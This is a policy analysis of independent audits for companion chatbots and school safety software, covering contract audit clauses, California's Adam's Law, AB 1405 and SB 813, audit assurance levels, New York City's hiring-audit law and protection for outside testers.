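Attorneys general can also investigate a company under consumer protection law, as Texas did with Pieces, but they usually need a reason to suspect it first.

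### Audit rights in a contract

Hospitals and school districts can negotiate rights that no statute gives them, because they can refuse to buy. Four clauses would cover most of what they need to check a safety protocol. An invented version for a school district might read like this:

> Each month, the supplier sends the district a file of all alerts about its pupils, with the time of each message, flag, review and notification, the reviewer's decision and the classifier's version. The district may send up to 100 scripted messages a term from test accounts, without telling the supplier when. The supplier tells the district within 24 hours if an alert fails or arrives late, or if it learns that its software missed a pupil who came to harm. The supplier also gives five working days' notice before it changes the model, prompt or classifier. If the change is urgent, it tells the district within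 a day.

GoGuardian's 24/7 service, for example, exports alert outcomes in a spreadsheet. For a hospital, the most valuable export is the scores of patients the software did not flag. The Michigan researchers needed those scores to count the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed.

The right to export data should continue after the service ends. Lawrence, Kansas, replaced Gaggle while pupils were suing the district, and a district in that position may need the old supplier's records long after it stops using the software.

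The limit of 100 seeded tests protects reviewers' time. The district also has to warn a few of its staff about the tests, because someone might otherwise send the police to look for a fictional pupil.

A large district can probably get all four clauses, but a small one may get none. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest ones for fields such as health. Their proposal covers the most capable AI systems, but a state education department could do the same for school software by negotiating one set of terms for every district. Users of companion apps have no institution to bargain for them, so they depend on legislation.

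### How California's audit requirement disappeared and came back

In July 2025, SB 243 still required operators of companion chatbots to submit to regular independent third-party audits. A staff analysis for the California Legislature that month also lists a duty to publish a high-level summary of the results free of charge. The Legislature's analysis of the 4 September version lists neither duty, and the bill became law without them. TechNet and other trade groups had argued that audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users.

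Other California bills also lost their audit clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from July, lists clauses that legislators removed from a law on the most advanced AI models and from a bill on bias in health AI. The governor vetoed a children's chatbot bill whose earlier version had contained an audit clause. By the date of the analysis, California had enacted no independent audit requirement for AI.

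The committee thought the main obstacle was that nobody had established who was qualified to audit, what standards they should use, or how to keep them independent. It quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The criticism was fair, although companies had little reason to pay for audits that no law required, and without that demand the profession was unlikely to grow.

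In September 2026 the governor signed three laws on AI auditing. Adam's Law (SB 1119) requires audits of companion chatbots open to children, AB 1405 regulates the auditors, and SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with particular expertise.

### The audit under Adam's Law

According to the text on GovBuddy, an operator that admits children must complete its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029 or before it first releases a companion chatbot, whichever is later, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major update if its own risk assessment shows that the update increases the risk to children. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit for another law counts if its scope is substantially similar.

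The auditor has a right to all the documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. Time stamps and reviewers' decisions probably count as documentation if the operator recorded them. The law doesn't mention access to the live product or interviews with staff.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the operator has established policies to comply with the law and followed them. The report must describe any material deviations, the operator's internal controls, its measures against harm, and the tests the operator ran to see whether those measures work. The auditor doesn't have to repeat any of the tests.

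Suppose the auditor delivers her report on 15 December 2028. The operator has 30 business days, until about the end of January, to send the attorney general a summary. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. By 15 March, 90 days after receiving the report, the operator must post a "high-level summary" of the results on its website.

The full report remains confidential. The attorney general may obtain it for cause and use it in enforcement, but must first allow the operator another 30 business days to hand it over. The operator may redact trade secrets and private information, but must give a basis for withholding them.

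This arrangement makes it hard for the attorney general to discover a problem from the audit itself. The attorney general needs cause to request the full report, and the most obvious source is a summary submitted by the operator. Complaints are a better source, because the attorney general must set up a public system for receiving them by January 2028. Outside tests, such as the October 2026 tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts, could also provide cause.

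The public may learn very little. An operator could probably comply by posting a paragraph about how an independent auditor had examined its policies and found them comprehensive. It could also post something like this invented summary, which is no longer and reveals no trade secrets:

> The auditor examined version 4.2 between 2 October and 30 November 2028. She sent 100 scripted messages from ordinary accounts, and the app displayed helplines after 96. Of 200 alerts to parents, 183 arrived within our one-hour limit. She did not read any unflagged conversations, so the audit did not measure the detection rate for real users.

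Anthropic has proposed a more open arrangement for audits of catastrophic risks, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the proposal. The evaluator would publish its own review of the company's risk report and say whether the company had redacted too much. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns. Adam's Law could have required auditors to do the same, or at least required operators to publish the auditor's own summary.

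Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law and $15,000 for an intentional one. It isn't obvious how a court would count the children affected by a missing audit. Families can sue over several of the law's other duties, such as the crisis protocol, but not over the audit.

### Which version of the audit section applies

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. The longer version sets rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The shorter version, which omits both requirements, applies if AB 1405 is chaptered (filed as law by the Secretary of State) and takes effect on or before 1 January 2027.

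Both conditions should be met. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the bill, records that it was chaptered on 9 September 2026. California laws normally take effect on 1 January after they are signed, and AB 1405 sets later dates only for particular duties, such as registration. It should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, the last qualifying day, and the shorter version will apply.

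AB 1405 supplies most of the missing independence rules. It covers any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law, and Adam's Law describes a child safety audit in almost the same words. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with California's Government Operations Agency before they offer or conduct such an audit, and registered auditors must follow the rules in the last column below.

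| Safeguard | Longer version of Adam's Law, which should not apply | AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Not mentioned, though it would probably count as such an interest |
| Auditing one's own work | Not mentioned | Banned |
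| Staff who used to work for the operator | Not mentioned | A 12-month wait if they had a material role in what the audit covers |
| Seeking a job with the operator | Not mentioned | Banned during the audit |
| Signature | Under penalty of perjury | Signed and dated |
| Limits of the audit | Methods and the kind of information reviewed | Anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in access |

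AB 1405 is stricter about employment conflicts of interest, although legislators weakened one provision. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the operator for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, they may start negotiating for one the day after the audit ends.

The law also protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct to the state, and auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, so accounting firms will probably do much of this work. These firms are good at checking whether a company follows its procedures, but they will need clinicians to judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager.

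The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, the day registration becomes compulsory. An auditor who finishes in 2028 will therefore probably be unregistered and not bound by AB 1405's independence rules, which apply only to registered auditors. Adam's Law still calls for an "independent third-party auditor", but the shorter version doesn't define independence. An operator could hire the consultants who designed its crisis protocol and argue that they qualify because they are a separate company.

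Another clause, which may cause disputes, provides that AB 1405 does not "affect" audits required by other laws that become operative before its own "effective dates". If those dates include the start of registration in 2029, an operator could argue that its child safety audits are permanently exempt from the independence rules. A court would probably reject this, since legislators seem to have cut those rules from Adam's Law because AB 1405 contained them. The agency could settle both questions by regulation before the first audits begin. Until it does, a school or parent reading a 2028 audit summary should check whether the auditor claims to have followed AB 1405's rules voluntarily.

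### SB 813's verification organisations

SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. These organisations may charge market rates but may not accept pay that depends on their findings. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over lapses in cybersecurity or misleading audit reports.

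The framework is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, so no company has to hire an auditor. Companies do have one incentive, because an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This is a sensible compromise because a family's lawyer can still argue that the audit was superficial. A full legal defence, like Utah's for mental health chatbots, would encourage companies to look for the easiest audit that qualified.

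An earlier draft would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. The final law mostly sets requirements for the organisations themselves, so two of them could assess the same chatbot by different methods and reach different conclusions. For companion products, the working groups that the agency must convene could usefully start by agreeing on a definition of each trigger and a set of test cases.

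Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit." That is probably too early for companion chatbots, because SB 813's criteria aren't due until 2028 and AB 1405's registry needn't open until 2029.

### How much assurance an audit provides

An auditor can write "we found no serious problems" after two weeks with a product or two years with the company. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state one of four assurance levels for each audit. They designed the levels for the companies that build the most capable models, but the risks they want auditors to cover include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, so the levels are relevant to companion products too. The third column shows how the levels would apply to an invented companion app for teenagers.

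| Level | Time and access | What an auditor of the companion app could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Test access and a small amount of internal information | Run scripted conversations with the classifier on and off, read the full protocol and interview a few key staff |
| 2, moderate | Months. Samples of logs, records of past incidents and interviews across the company | Compare alert times with the phone company's records, read flagged and unflagged conversations, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that users get the model that was tested |
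| 3, high | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Follow each change to the prompt or classifier as it happens, and withdraw a finding that a change has made obsolete |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams | Visit the review centre unannounced at 02:00, and use secure hardware to confirm what software is running |

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could confirm that the helplines appear, but not how long real families wait for an alert. At level 2, they could check the waiting times and estimate how many real cases the classifier misses. Neither level is likely to expose deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 unfeasible, but thought that enough investment might make them possible during 2027.

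They recommend level 1 as a starting point for the most capable AI systems in general and level 2 for the leading companies. A companion app that admits children should probably have a level 2 audit, because most of what parents want to know is in the logs. Levels 3 and 4 would cost too much for most apps, but notifying the auditor of every change is an inexpensive part of level 3 that would let her repeat her seeded tests the same day.

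An audit under Adam's Law doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. The auditor may see more documents than at level 1, but she doesn't have to send the chatbot any messages. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, but Adam's Law allows two years between audits. The exception for risky updates is weak protection because it applies only if the operator judges that the risk has increased.

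### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit law can fail even when its requirements look clear. Since July 2023, it has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check those tools for bias each year, and to publish a summary of the audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

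Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. The researchers also suspected that employers withheld bad results. A published audit that shows bias could invite a discrimination lawsuit, so a lawyer might advise a company that it is safer to ignore the law.

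Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy could no longer see the earlier results there.

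The audits were often incomplete. They report how often a tool selects people from each group, and divide each group's rate by the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, which just meets a common rule of thumb in American employment law. But if another 25 women left the question about sex blank and none of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often turn an apparently acceptable result into a bad one. The audit law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would still have complied.

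New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline by calling about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

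Enforcement may now improve, though it has taken more than three years to get this far. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has more money and staff, has set up a research and analytics division, and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions.

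California has avoided some of these mistakes. Operators must send the attorney general a summary of every audit, so the office can at least see who has filed. It should publish the summaries in one dated archive, because otherwise parents will have to search each company's website, as Gerchick and colleagues did. The attorney general could also read a random sample of full reports each year, as the comptroller's staff did with the hiring audits, but legislators would first have to remove the "for cause" condition.

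### Costs, secrets and who pays the auditor

A basic audit need not be ruinous even for startups, which have the strongest case against compulsory audits. Suppose two clinicians spend a combined 40 hours writing and labelling 100 scripted cases, and a tester spends 20 hours running them. Reading 300 randomly chosen flags at five minutes each takes 25 hours, checking time stamps and version records takes 15, and writing the report takes 20. At $200 an hour, the 120 hours would cost $24,000. If the app flagged all 100 cases, its miss rate on similar cases would probably be below 3%, and the auditor would know the share of correct flags to within about six percentage points. Finding the real users whom the classifier missed is much more expensive, and this audit would not do it.

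The exemption in Adam's Law for operators with revenue below $500 million protects startups, but also many companies with large numbers of young users. Character.AI had millions of them, but it sold for about $32 million at auction, so its revenue is very unlikely to have reached the threshold. An exemption based on the number of children who use a service would make more sense. Operators below the limit could have a basic audit like the one above instead of none.

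Trade secrets are a good reason to keep some evidence confidential. An auditor might see a classifier's threshold, a system prompt or the exact wording of test messages, all of which a competitor could copy. Reviewing this evidence on-site largely prevents that. But a competitor would learn almost nothing about how a product works from knowing that 183 of 200 alerts arrived on time. The legislature justified keeping the full reports confidential by the need to protect companies' proprietary information. That need doesn't explain why the public summary isn't required to include any figures.

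Companies pay their own auditors, which is a harder problem to solve. California's rules should stop the crudest conflict, a fee that depends on a good result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again in two years still has a reason to be lenient. An operator could also dismiss an auditor who was finding problems and hire another. The duty to send a summary begins only when the operator receives a finished report, so the attorney general might never hear of the first auditor.

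Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body that audits the auditors. They also want researchers to explore other ways of paying for audits. Anthropic's proposal mentions government money or a pooled fund. For companion chatbots, each operator could pay into a fund according to its number of users, and the state could assign auditors from the registry at random. Operators could no longer choose a specialist, so the state would first need enough qualified auditors. A cheaper improvement would be to make operators report every auditor they hire, including any they dismiss.

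Critics also worry that auditors will check only paperwork. Adam's Law does little to prevent this, since a company could pass with excellent documents and a classifier that misses half of all real cases. AB 1405 helps a little by requiring auditors to list what they didn't assess, so an auditor who never used the product would have to say so in her report. But the operator can leave this out of the public summary. The Government Operations Agency could make seeded tests, with a minimum number of cases, part of the professional standards for these audits. Paperwork audits still have some value, because companies must record their response times before they can show them to an auditor.

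### Protection for people who test without permission

The most informative tests of companion products so far have come from outsiders who didn't need the company's permission. Many of these tests use accounts for invented teenagers, so a company could cite its terms of service to close the accounts or threaten to sue. A charity with only one lawyer might drop a test after one letter threatening a lawsuit.

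Age checks may make such tests harder. Under Adam's Law, operators will normally rely on an age range that the phone's operating system or the app store supplies. A tester who wants to test the teenage version of an app may have to set up a whole device with a false age, and so breach several companies' terms.

None of California's three new laws protects these testers, even if they find that a chatbot's alerts don't work. Adam's Law lets anyone report an incident to the operator, and AB 1405 does protect an auditor's employee who reports the auditor. Companies can grant special access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did for Transluce, but they can refuse it to critics.

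Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which are legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practice. They add that such protection must not leave a gap in liability, so a tester who harmed somebody would still have to answer for it. A safe harbour for tests of crisis responses could have these conditions:

- The tester uses only invented users and never tries to see real people's data.
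- Before starting, she deposits her scripts and schedule with a university or regulator. This shows that she planned a test, and stops her from reporting only the failures.
- The linked parent account belongs to someone on her team, who can cancel any call to the police.
- She limits the number of cases that human reviewers will have to read.
- She gives the company her results two weeks before she publishes them, and leaves out wording that could help users avoid detection.

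In return, the company could not sue her or close her own accounts for breaking its terms. Legislators could write this protection into law, but a company could also promise it in its terms of service without waiting for them. A school choosing between two suppliers could ask each whether it has made that promise.
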